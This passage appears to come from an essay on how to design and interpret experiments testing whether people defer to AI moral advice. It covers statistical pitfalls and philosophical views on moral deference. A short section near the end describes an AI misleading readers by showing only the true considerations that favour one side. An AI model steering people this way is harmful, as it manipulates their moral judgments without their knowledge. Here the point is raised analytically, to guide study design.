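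Showing that a difference is small can take even more people. If the true difference between two groups is zero and the variance is 0.2, a researcher needs about 1,370 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of passing an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. She can reduce this number by asking people for an answer before they see the advice, as Landes and colleagues did, but people may then stick to their first answer.

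### Ceilings, and too few dilemmas

If 96 per cent of people agree after reading the verdict alone, adding reasons can raise agreement by at most 4 percentage points, however good the reasons or large the sample. Krügel and colleagues chose the footbridge dilemma because advice had strongly influenced people's answers to it before, and they thought this would help them see how much the argument contributed. But the more people the verdict alone persuades, the less the argument can add. In their study, 77 per cent agreed with ChatGPT's bare verdict, which left room for an increase of up to 23 points, so a ceiling effect can't explain the whole result.

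Sliders have ceilings too. In Landes and colleagues' third experiment, answers before the advice averaged 25 with a standard deviation of 31.5, so many people must have started at or near 50, the altruistic end. Someone who is certain that the promise matters and someone who is only fairly confident may both answer 50. If an argument moves a person from certain to fairly confident, it has had an effect, but the slider can't show it. The best precaution is to pilot the dilemmas and keep those on which neither the question alone nor the verdict alone leads nearly everyone to the same answer.

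The choice of dilemmas also adds uncertainty that extra participants can't reduce. Suppose the effect of adding reasons to a verdict varies across everyday dilemmas with a standard deviation of 8 points. A study of two randomly chosen dilemmas would have a standard error of at least 8 / √2, or 5.7 points, even with a million participants. With 20 dilemmas, the minimum falls to 1.8 points. Confidence intervals that account only for the sampling of participants, including all the recalculated ones above, are therefore too narrow for a claim about moral advice in general.

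Krügel and colleagues used only one dilemma, so their experiment can't show how much the effect varies between dilemmas. In a University of Southern Denmark interview about their earlier study, one of the researchers said that ChatGPT's influence "depends on the issue". Wolff likewise concluded from four studies that how far advice persuaded people depended partly on features of the dilemma.

Landes and colleagues chose the two dilemmas in their third experiment, about a laptop and a used car, from the six in their first. The AI advice had made a significant difference on three of the six, and they dropped one of those three because it would have needed too many participants. This was a sensible way to find advice that persuades people, but it leaves open how reasons and bare recommendations compare on dilemmas where the original advice had less effect. Their statistical model also allowed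 for differences between participants but not between dilemmas, so its results apply only to these two dilemmas.

A better study would use perhaps 20 dilemmas, give each participant several of them in the same condition, and let the effect of the advice vary by dilemma in the analysis. The researcher would also have to account for repeated answers from the same person, because these provide less information than the same number of answers from different people.

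### Excluding people after they have read the advice

Krügel and colleagues analysed only participants who could correctly identify, at the end of the study, who had advised them and what the advice was. They announced this rule in advance, so they couldn't choose exclusions to suit the results, but the exclusions could still introduce bias because the advice can affect who is excluded.

Suppose an AI recommends selling the laptop to the online buyer, giving reasons to 100 people and only its verdict to another 100. Neither text changes anyone's mind, and in each group 60 people would sell and 40 would keep the promise. Everyone who read the reasons remembers the recommendation. In the verdict-only group, 20 of the 40 who would keep the promise weren't paying attention, and later assume that the AI shared their view. Excluding those 20 for misremembering the recommendation leaves 80 people,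 60 of whom agree with the AI. Agreement is then 75 per cent without reasons and 60 per cent with them, so the verdict alone wrongly appears more persuasive.

In the published totals, 681 of those who passed had read advice for the sacrifice and 588 had read advice against it. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in 100, so the advice may well have affected who passed.

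After exclusions, the moral advisor condition had 334 people who had read an argument and 288 who hadn't. That difference could be due to chance. But if the two groups started out equal, and the missing 46 people all disagreed with the advice given without an argument, including them would lower agreement in that group from about 79.5 to 69 per cent. Agreement among those who read an argument was 78.5 per cent, so arguments would have raised agreement by almost 10 points. This is close to a worst case, but it shows that exclusions could hide a meaningful effect.

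A researcher can avoid the problem by checking attention before she assigns people to conditions and then analysing everyone she assigned. She can also report separate results for people who remember the advice. Landes and colleagues excluded only 25 of 688 people for failing attention checks in their third experiment, which leaves much less room for this bias.

### Why measuring the path doesn't identify it

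Even a precise estimate of F − R wouldn't reveal what people were thinking, so researchers often try to measure it. After giving the advice, they ask participants how convincing the reasons were, then calculate how much of the advice's effect passes through those ratings. This is *mediation analysis*, and the variable that supposedly carries the effect is the *mediator*.

Krügel and colleagues asked participants afterwards how plausible the advice was and how much moral authority the advisor had, each on a scale from 0 to 6, but they didn't run a full mediation analysis. Among people who followed reasoned advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its plausibility at 4.31, while those who thought the same advice came from a moral advisor rated it at 3.79. The ChatGPT group rated their advisor's authority lower, at 2.79 compared with 3.19. The researchers suggest that people first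 followed the advice and then justified doing so. On their account, people couldn't appeal to much authority in ChatGPT's case, so they told themselves that its advice was plausible.

They consider the reverse explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible, and reject it because random assignment should have made the groups alike. But random assignment makes whole groups alike, and these ratings come only from the people who followed the advice. Suppose people follow advice only when its plausibility and the adviser's authority add up to enough. Because ChatGPT has less authority, the people who follow it will mostly be those who found its advice especially plausible. The ratings would then differ in this way without any self-justification. Among all participants who read an argument, including those who didn't follow the advice, the ratings were much closer,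 at 3.95 for ChatGPT and 3.76 for the moral advisor.

Asking for the ratings before the answer would help with the order of events, but a deeper problem would remain, because something else could affect both. Suppose half of the participants in the laptop study have an easy-going uncle. Of these, 70 per cent find the AI's reasons convincing and 80 per cent would sell, whatever they thought of the reasons. Among the rest, the figures are 30 and 40 per cent. Then 68 per cent of the people who found the reasons convincing would sell, compared with 52 per cent of everyone else. Finding the reasons convincing seems to raise selling by 16 percentage points, but having an easy-going uncle explains the whole difference. Adjusting for uncles would solve this, but nobody can list everything that might affect both the rating and the answer.

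To calculate how much of the reasons' effect on Ruth goes through her finding them convincing, a researcher would need to know how she would answer if she read them but her opinion of the case for selling stayed what it would have been without them. Nobody can observe that. Researchers usually assume that, among people who read the same text and have the same measured characteristics, the mediator is as good as random. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, prove that without such an assumption, an ordinary experiment with a yes-or-no mediator and outcome can't even determine whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

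It doesn't solve the problem either to run one experiment showing that the advice changes the mediator and another showing that the mediator changes the answer. Suppose the AI's reasons convince 40 people in 100 that the uncle wouldn't mind. These 40 are touched by his kindness and decide that he deserves the laptop. The other 60 aren't convinced, but would sell if they were. In the first experiment, the reasons raise the belief that he wouldn't mind by 40 points. In the second, making everyone believe this raises selling by 20 points, because 60 people become willing to sell and 40 become unwilling. The researcher concludes that the reasons encourage selling through this belief, when they actually reduce selling by 40 points that way.

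### Changing the path

Randomising the mediator as well as the advice gets closer to an answer. In Imai and colleagues' parallel design, one group of participants is in an experiment that randomises only the advice, and another is in an experiment that randomises both. Even this design identifies the indirect effect only if the mediator has the same effect on each person with and without the advice. That seems unlikely for moral advice, since people may respond to combinations, as Joan does.

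More modestly, a researcher can ask how much of an effect disappears when she blocks a path. To block deference, she could tell half of the people in the reasons-only and full-advice groups, before they read anything, that a random draw decides which side the AI supports. If adding the verdict raises agreement by 13 points normally but by 4 points among people who know about the draw, the 9-point difference depended on people thinking the AI meant its verdict.

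Those 9 points may come partly from people who took the AI's word directly and partly from people who agreed because its apparent conviction made its reasons seem stronger. This design can't separate the two. The remaining 4 points may come from people whom the verdict prompted to think of reasons for themselves, but also from people who forgot about the draw or didn't believe in it, in which case 9 points is too low. The calculation is also valid only if telling people about the draw has no other effect on how they respond to the verdict. If it annoys them into rejecting whatever the AI recommends, the estimate of deference will be too high.

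Imai and colleagues also propose a *crossover design*, in which each person goes through two rounds. The second reverses the treatment but keeps the mediator at its first-round value. This works only if the first round doesn't affect responses in the second, so Ruth would have to forget what she had read about the uncle. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests that interviewing people again weeks later could make this assumption more plausible, at extra cost. Imai and colleagues mention an immigration survey that left about two weeks between rounds and found little carry-over. That may not be long enough for moral advice, because the changes that Teng and colleagues measured after their chatbot conversations were still present two weeks later.

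Researchers can't assign people to weigh reasons carefully, but they can encourage it. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) recommends such *encouragement designs* for mediators that researchers can't manipulate directly. In the laptop study, a random half of each group could earn a small bonus for explaining how each of the AI's points applies to their own uncle. The results would apply only to people who think harder because of the bonus. They would be valid only if the bonus made nobody think less and the task affected answers only through the extra thinking. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because writing about their uncle may make people care more about disappointing him.

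## What it shows when agreement depends on seeing the verdict

Suppose the laptop study goes perfectly, with large samples and a reasons-only text from which nobody can guess the verdict. Agreement with the AI is 55 per cent with the reasons alone and 68 per cent when people also see the verdict. Assuming the verdict put nobody off, 13 people in 100 agree only if they know what the AI concluded. Two interpretations of this result could both be correct. One is that these people took a chatbot's word on a moral question, so their agreement is no evidence that the chatbot was right. The other is that they did what sensible people do with a good adviser.

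### What the agreement is worth as evidence

The worried researcher can appeal to Goldman's rule that agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the opinion is true than when it is false. The footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues comes close to testing this. When people knew that a bare verdict came from ChatGPT, 77 per cent agreed with it, whether it favoured or opposed the sacrifice, so they were as likely to agree with the wrong answer as with the right one. Hearing that a reader agreed therefore gives an outsider who already knows ChatGPT's verdict no further evidence about whether the sacrifice is right.

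When people agree with an AI more often, their agreement can be weaker evidence that the AI is right. Suppose that people who read only the AI's reasons agree with 60 per cent of its right verdicts and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. If an outsider thinks the AI is equally likely to be right or wrong, hearing that one of these readers agreed with it should make the outsider 60 per cent confident that it is right. Now suppose that people who also see the verdict agree with 85 per cent of the right verdicts and 75 per cent of the wrong ones. Average agreement has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, but hearing that one of these readers agreed should make the outsider only 53 per cent confident (85 / (85 + 75)).

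However, some of the 13 people may not be deferring. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, counts a belief as deferential only if someone else's belief sustains it. Advice can prompt a belief that the hearer then holds for her own reasons. Ruth might find the three points about the laptop inconclusive, see that the AI recommends selling, and only then think properly about her uncle. The verdict prompted her belief, but she no longer relies on it, so learning that the verdict was chosen at random should barely change her mind. A retraction is therefore a better test of deference than F − R alone.

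### How deferring can be reasonable

The relaxed researcher can point out that a verdict is information. Suppose Nora is 50 per cent confident that selling the laptop to the online buyer is right, and assessing the AI's reasons raises her confidence to 60 per cent. She then learns that the AI recommends selling. She believes it gets 80 per cent of such questions right, whichever option is correct, and that its mistakes are unrelated to hers.

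The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. After Nora reads the reasons, her odds that selling is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time is four times as likely to recommend selling when it is right as when it is wrong, so the recommendation multiplies her odds by 4. Her new odds are 6 to 1, which makes her about 86 per cent confident.

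The extra confidence makes sense if the AI took more into account than it wrote down. Four sentences can't convey how much each consideration matters or which objections the AI rejected. The verdict gives Nora a rough summary of all that.

Nora's brother starts out on the uncle's side, only 30 per cent confident that selling is right. He gives the reasons and the verdict exactly the same weight as she does. In each condition, this is where he would end up:

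| Condition | Confidence that selling is right | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 30% | Keep the promise |
| Reasons-only | 39% | Keep the promise |
| Verdict-only | 63% | Sell to the online buyer |
| Full-advice | 72% | Sell to the online buyer |

Nora's brother gives the same answers as Colin in all four conditions, although Colin skimmed the advice and Nora's brother weighed every point in it. He is still deferring, since he gives weight to the verdict because the AI holds it. But if the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, he gives its verdict the correct weight. Verdict dependence therefore doesn't show that people were careless.

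### Where the 80 per cent comes from

How far the verdict should move Nora depends on how often the AI is right, which we assumed was 80 per cent of the time. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, its verdict should raise her confidence from 60 to 69 per cent. If it does no better than a coin toss, her confidence should stay at 60 per cent. But there is no answer key, so she can't check how often the AI has been right.

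Nora can't use her own agreement as a substitute for the AI's track record, because she agrees on the assumption that the AI is reliable. Suppose the AI tosses a coin to choose each verdict, then writes three plausible sentences in its favour. In each of 100 dilemmas, the reasons make Nora 60 per cent confident in the AI's answer, and seeing the verdict raises her confidence to 86 per cent. She agrees with the AI on all 100. If she then treats her agreement as its track record, the AI scores 100 out of 100, and an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time would have got the same score.

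A researcher can make the same circular argument with a larger sample. She finds that most people agree with an AI's full advice, concludes that the AI gives good moral advice, and then argues that people are reasonable to defer to it because its advice is good. If a study chooses the AI's verdict at random without telling participants, they may be reasonable to defer to it, but their deference gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

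Howell considers a general version of this problem. To check whether a moral adviser has been right in the past, you have to recognise the right answers, and if you can do that, you seem not to need the adviser. He thinks there are ways to solve it. You might judge well about one range of moral questions, check the adviser on those, and rely on it for others. You might accept other people's word that it is reliable, as most of us do with scientists. And if you had to prove every source reliable before learning from it, you would need another source for each proof and would end up knowing nothing.

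These replies work well for someone deciding whom to ask, but they help the researcher less. An AI that handles obvious cases well, such as whether to torture people for fun, may still be bad at weighing a promise against $100. If people vouch for a chatbot because they have agreed with it, and they agreed because they deferred, the original problem remains. And even if people are entitled to trust an adviser without proof, their trust doesn't prove that the adviser is reliable.

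Deference is harder still to justify on controversial questions, even for Sliwa, who has no general objection to moral deference. In *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), she imagines someone who has bought what may be a Monet and finds that distinguished experts disagree about it. He can't settle the matter by believing one expert, because another would have told him the opposite. Sliwa thinks the same is true of asking a friend whether it is wrong to eat meat. Singer and colleagues deliberately kept dilemmas that divided people, so the laptop question may be controversial in this way too.

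A researcher can learn something about an AI's reliability without an answer key by checking its consistency. Tennant and colleagues found that reordering the considerations can change a model's judgment. If reordering reverses an AI's verdict on 20 per cent of two-option dilemmas, and each dilemma has one right answer, the AI must be wrong under one of the two orders in every such case, so its average accuracy across both orders can't be higher than 90 per cent. This is only an upper limit, because an AI that always recommended taking the money would be perfectly consistent however often it was wrong. The reasons-only group gives some independent evidence of reliability, since its members can agree with the AI without having assumed that it is reliable.

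### When the reasons make the verdict redundant

Nora's calculation also assumes that the verdict tells her something the reasons didn't. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, explains how one piece of evidence can make another redundant, or *screen it off*. Suppose a detective finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. They are evidence of guilt because they suggest the suspect was there. But if the detective already knows the suspect was there when the crime took place, the fingerprints add nothing. In general, C screens off B as evidence for A if B supports A by itself but adds no support once C is known.

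If the AI had relied only on the three considerations that Nora read, and she had assessed them correctly, its verdict would give her no further evidence, and she should stay at 60 per cent after learning it. If she moved to 86, she would be counting the same considerations twice.

Weatherson, in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, holds that evidence screens off any judgment based on it, so the judgment adds no support once you have the evidence. But if the other person may have evidence you lack, their judgment suggests that this evidence exists, which gives you good reason to adjust your view. A chatbot has learned from far more text than Nora will ever read, so its verdict could reflect something useful about how promises between relatives turn out. But the researcher may also have instructed it to argue for the sale, in which case its verdict could simply reflect that instruction,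 which is no evidence about what Nora should do.

Some philosophers would let the verdict count even if Nora and the AI had the same evidence, because she might have assessed it badly. Weatherson discusses an example from David Christensen, in which two friends who are usually equally good at splitting restaurant bills work out their shares with a 20 per cent tip. One calculates that they owe $42 each, and the other $45. Christensen thinks the first should become about equally confident in the two answers. Weatherson supposes the bill is $70 and disagrees, because half of $70 is $35, a 20 per cent tip on that is $7, and the total is plainly $42.

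One way to defend Christensen is to say that once a person has made a judgment, the judgment replaces the evidence behind it. The first friend then has only his own opinion to set against an equally good one. Weatherson replies that this can't be right in general, because the friend would then form a second judgment based on the first, the second would replace the first, and a third would replace the second, until he had no evidence left.

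Even if Weatherson is right about the bill, Nora is in a weaker position because she can't calculate how far the uncle's disappointment outweighs $100. If a good adviser reads the same three points and firmly favors one side, she may reasonably suspect that she has misjudged their weight.

To test whether people respond to this kind of information, a researcher could ask participants to imagine either an adviser who knows only the three points on the page or one who has considered many others and is showing only three. Nora should give the verdict more weight in the second case, while Colin, who just takes the adviser's word, should give it the same weight in both. Participants would have to imagine the adviser because the researcher can't honestly tell them that a language model relied on only three considerations.

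### Does an authority's view replace your own reasons?

Nora combined the verdict with her own assessment of the reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks this is the wrong way to treat a real authority. On her view, the authority's belief should replace your own reasons about the question rather than be added to them. Philosophers call this *preemption*. If Nora did this, she would set aside her 60 per cent and end up at 80 instead of 86. Her brother would also end up at 80, instead of 72.

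The main argument for preemption is that people do worse when they second-guess someone who knows better. Suppose Nora is right about 60 per cent of dilemmas and the AI about 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 44 dilemmas out of 100, and the AI is right about 32 of those. Nora gets 80 right if she follows the AI every time, but only 60 if she sticks to her own view whenever they disagree.

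But this doesn't show that her own reasons should stop counting. If she combines them with the verdict as before, she still sides with the AI whenever they disagree, but less confidently than when they agree. She should be less confident, because the AI is right in 73 per cent of the dilemmas on which they disagree and 86 per cent of those on which they agree.

Sliwa's example makes complete replacement look dangerous. You ask a trustworthy doctor what to take for a headache, and he recommends a spoonful of cyanide. You should not set aside what you know about cyanide. Jennifer Lackey raises a similar objection against Zagzebski and prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh with everything else. Constantin and Grundmann defend a revised form of preemption. They agree that you should stop relying on your own reasons about the question once you know what an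 authority thinks, but they deny that this requires blind trust. A recommendation to take cyanide is strong evidence that the speaker isn't an authority, and you can still use evidence of that kind.

The share of people who agree with the AI can't easily show which of these things people do, since Nora and her brother choose the sale on either view. A confidence slider would be more useful. If the verdict replaces people's own reasons, those who started on opposite sides should end up equally confident, and better reasons shouldn't make anyone more confident unless they make the AI look more authoritative. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between good reasons and a bare recommendation, which fits replacement but fits several other explanations just as well. Their participants also moved away from the advice when the reasons were absurd, so they were still judging the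 advice for themselves. Constantin and Grundmann could reply that these participants had stopped regarding the chatbot as an authority.

### What might be wrong with deferring to a reliable AI

Even if someone solved the problem of the answer key and the AI really were right 80 per cent of the time, many philosophers would feel uneasy about Colin. *A plea for moral deference* lists words they have used for moral deference, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

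Their unease needs explaining, because people defer to others on other subjects all the time. In a passage that Sliwa quotes, Sarah McGrath points out that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people are presumably better able than others to discover them. Deferring to those people should then seem no stranger than deferring on science or geography. Some philosophers conclude that there are no such facts. Others look for something that deference leaves out even when it leads to the right answer.

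Hills argues that deference leaves out moral understanding. Understanding helps people with new cases and also allows them to do the right thing for the right reasons. She uses Kant's comparison of two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth. She then adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change just because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to whatever makes honesty right, so in her view his action lacks moral worth too.

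Howell thinks this argument is mistaken. Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. She learned this from the priest, but he isn't her reason for acting on it. Colin could likewise keep a promise because breaking it would be wrong, even though he learned this from a chatbot.

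In his own objection, Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions, and that its users know to be reliable. He still thinks a person who relies on it lacks something. A generous person gives money, but she also feels glad to give it, notices when others need it, and has beliefs about giving that fit her wider outlook. Someone who learns from an app that he should give may do so with a selfish pang. If an app tells him that early abortion is permissible but not why, he may have no idea what to think about infanticide. On this account, the action can be perfectly right, and the fault lies in the person's character or in how it will develop.

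He also argues that the unease isn't really about trusting other people. If you lost your memory and discovered that you used to believe your wife's name was Lanie, you should probably believe it again. But if you discovered that you used to think abortion was wrong, it would seem odd to adopt that view just because you once held it, even though you have no special reason to think your former self was dishonest or incompetent.

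Hills doubts that deference has to leave a belief isolated. If someone tells you that helping the needy is right, that belief may fit well with everything else you think, and it could be a first step towards caring about helping them. A belief that you form yourself can be isolated too, if you "just see" that something is permissible and never connect it with anything else.

Sliwa denies that there is a general problem with moral testimony. She thinks philosophers have relied on peculiar examples, such as a man who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his suit. He is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer, but given that he doesn't, phoning someone is the best thing he can do.

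Her own examples are more ordinary. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether they can fairly ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They would benefit if the answer were yes, so they don't trust their own judgment and ask a friend. Thinking about it further might only help them talk themselves into what they want. The owner of the laptop is in a similar position, because she would like the extra $100. She may do better taking a disinterested adviser's word that she should keep her promise than carefully weighing the reasons herself and finding that they favour the money.

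David Enoch, who also defends moral deference, emphasises the risk to other people. Someone who knows that an adviser is more likely to be right, but still insists on deciding for herself, accepts a greater risk of wronging others in order to make the decision herself. The uncle, for example, might reasonably object to losing his laptop because someone else wanted to develop their own moral judgment.

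The disagreement is narrower than it seems. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't copy a temperate person who can. Howell thinks deferring may almost always be the right choice when learning the answer any other way would be burdensome. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post responding to Hills, grants that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but argues that this makes deference less than ideal rather than bad, since ignoring a reliable adviser doesn't give you understanding either.

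If the AI is reliable, people no longer have to worry that they can't identify an expert or that the AI will mislead them, but the objections about understanding and character remain. Colin still can't explain to his uncle why selling was right, or work out a similar case for himself. He may also feel nothing about breaking the promise. An AI that explained itself better might help, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. This makes the laptop study's transfer case important even if everyone agrees that the AI gives good advice.

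### Other reasons people may need the verdict

People may also depend on the verdict because the reasons are hard to weigh. Howell describes Sam, who has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. Sam can explain both sides of almost any moral question but can't choose between them, so he asks Google Morals which theory is true. A list of considerations wouldn't help him, because he already knows them.

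In a less extreme case, a woman asks a priest whether to lie to her parents about how well they raised her. She values honesty and also wants to honour her parents. The priest acts as a "moral calculator" and works out which of her own values should prevail. She defers to him only about how to weigh her values, which Howell finds less troubling than asking an adviser what to value. If people need the AI's verdict because they need help weighing their own values, F − R should be larger for dilemmas with strong considerations on both sides than for those with one obvious consideration.

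Other people may have trouble seeing the reasons at all. Hills recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism but is bad at spotting it. He recognises blatant cases, and some subtle ones after an explanation, but sometimes he can't see why the women he knows call a man sexist. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. If Peter took part in an experiment, he would agree only after seeing the verdict, and more reasons of the same kind might not help.

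The reasons-only text may also leave out a step. Suppose it says that neither the seller nor the uncle knew about the $300 price. A reader may not see why this matters unless the AI adds that a promise is less binding when both people have misunderstood what is at stake. A reader who also sees the recommendation to sell can work out the missing step herself. Her agreement then looks like deference, even though the groups differ because the reasons-only argument was incomplete. Adding the step to both texts would test this. If the gap between the groups closes without readers becoming better at guessing the verdict, the missing step was probably responsible.

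Finally, some people want to avoid making the decision. Sliwa describes a woman who always asks her mother what to do about hard moral questions, then blames her when things go wrong. She wants someone to hold responsible, and a list of considerations doesn't help because it leaves the choice with her. Krügel and colleagues similarly suggest that advice offers an escape from a dilemma. To test this explanation, the researcher could tell a random half of the participants, before they read anything, that they will have to defend their answer as their own without mentioning the AI. If seeing the verdict raises agreement much less in that half, people were probably using it to avoid responsibility. But expecting to defend their answer may also have made them think harder, so the result would be suggestive at best.

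Such people may not even believe the verdict. Howell says that he might wear whichever shirt his wife recommends without forming any opinion about how it looks. Similarly, a participant could choose the sale because the AI recommended it, without forming any opinion about whether it is right. Asking participants what the seller should do, and then separately how confident they are that this is right, would help identify people who give the AI's answer without believing it.

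### When the reasons persuade without the verdict

If agreement is just as high when people don't see the verdict, and the verdict hasn't leaked, they seem to have judged the matter for themselves, though they may still be wrong.

Howell also describes Alastair, a trained ethicist with strong intuitions who can answer every objection and make his opponents look silly. His reasoning contains a subtle mistake, so his conclusion is false. Anyone who listens to him may still find his reasons convincing, and his arguments would produce high agreement in a reasons-only condition.

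Weatherson describes a student, Frances, who correctly believes that she may lie to stop someone committing a terrible act. At university, brilliant Kantian professors give her much stronger arguments that lying is wrong than any she can offer in reply. Then a man with an axe comes to the door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks she should lie, although she now has excellent grounds for believing that she shouldn't. Her professors' expertise is also part of the example, but their arguments could have misled her even if she had read them without knowing who wrote them.

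An AI can mislead people without a flawed argument by choosing which true considerations to show them. Suppose that ten independent considerations bear on the laptop, five for selling it and five for keeping the promise, and that each multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 1.5. A reader who starts at 50 per cent and weighs all ten correctly stays there. If the AI shows her only three of the points for selling, and she weighs each correctly, she moves to odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 77 per cent, in favour of selling. Three points for keeping the promise would have made her 77 per cent confident of that instead.

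Selection like this is easy for a language model. GPT-4o wrote advice for both sides of every dilemma that Landes and colleagues used. If an AI can always produce a decent case for either side, a reader learns very little from seeing a decent case for one of them.

This is another reason to randomise the advised side. If the reasons for selling and the reasons for keeping the promise each persuade 15 people in 100, the reasons-only condition shows that the AI can persuade people, but not that it is more persuasive when it argues for the right answer. The researcher could also show the reasons-only group the best case for the other side and ask them again. People who still agree with the AI have at least considered what it left out, although someone listening to Alastair might pass this test too.

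Any pattern in a full set of results may therefore have more than one explanation. The table below shows invented percentages for agreement with the AI in the question-only, reasons-only, verdict-only and full-advice conditions, in that order.

| Pattern (Q, R, V, F) | Reading it supports | Rival reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 41, 65, 66 | People defer to the verdict, and the reasons don't persuade them. | The reasons omit a step, or the verdict prompts people to think of their own reasons. | Add the missing step. After people answer, tell them that a random draw chose the verdict. |
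| 40, 60, 41, 61 | The reasons persuade people, and the verdict adds almost nothing. | People guess the verdict from the reasons, and trust it because the AI seems to argue well. | Measure verdict leakage, then use a transfer case. |
| 40, 60, 60, 62 | Either the reasons or the verdict is enough for most of the people who can be persuaded. | The reasons-only group guessed the verdict and deferred to it. | Compare texts that leak the verdict with texts that don't. |
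| 40, 41, 42, 60 | People trust the verdict only after seeing how well the AI argues. | The verdict helps people see how the reasons fit together. | Keep the advice the same, but change the question so that the main reason no longer applies. |
| 40, 50, 55, 65 | The reasons and the verdict each persuade different people. | People who need both are as common as people who need either one, so they cancel out in the interaction. | Ask a random half of each group for an answer before the advice, and compare how individuals move. |
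| 40, 50, 65, 55 | The reasons make people less willing to follow the verdict. | The AI sounds less confident when it gives reasons. | Match the confidence of the two texts, and try stronger reasons. |
| 40, 41, 41, 42 | The advice has little effect. | It persuades some people and puts off about as many others. | Run an equivalence test, and look for movement in both directions among people who answered beforehand. |
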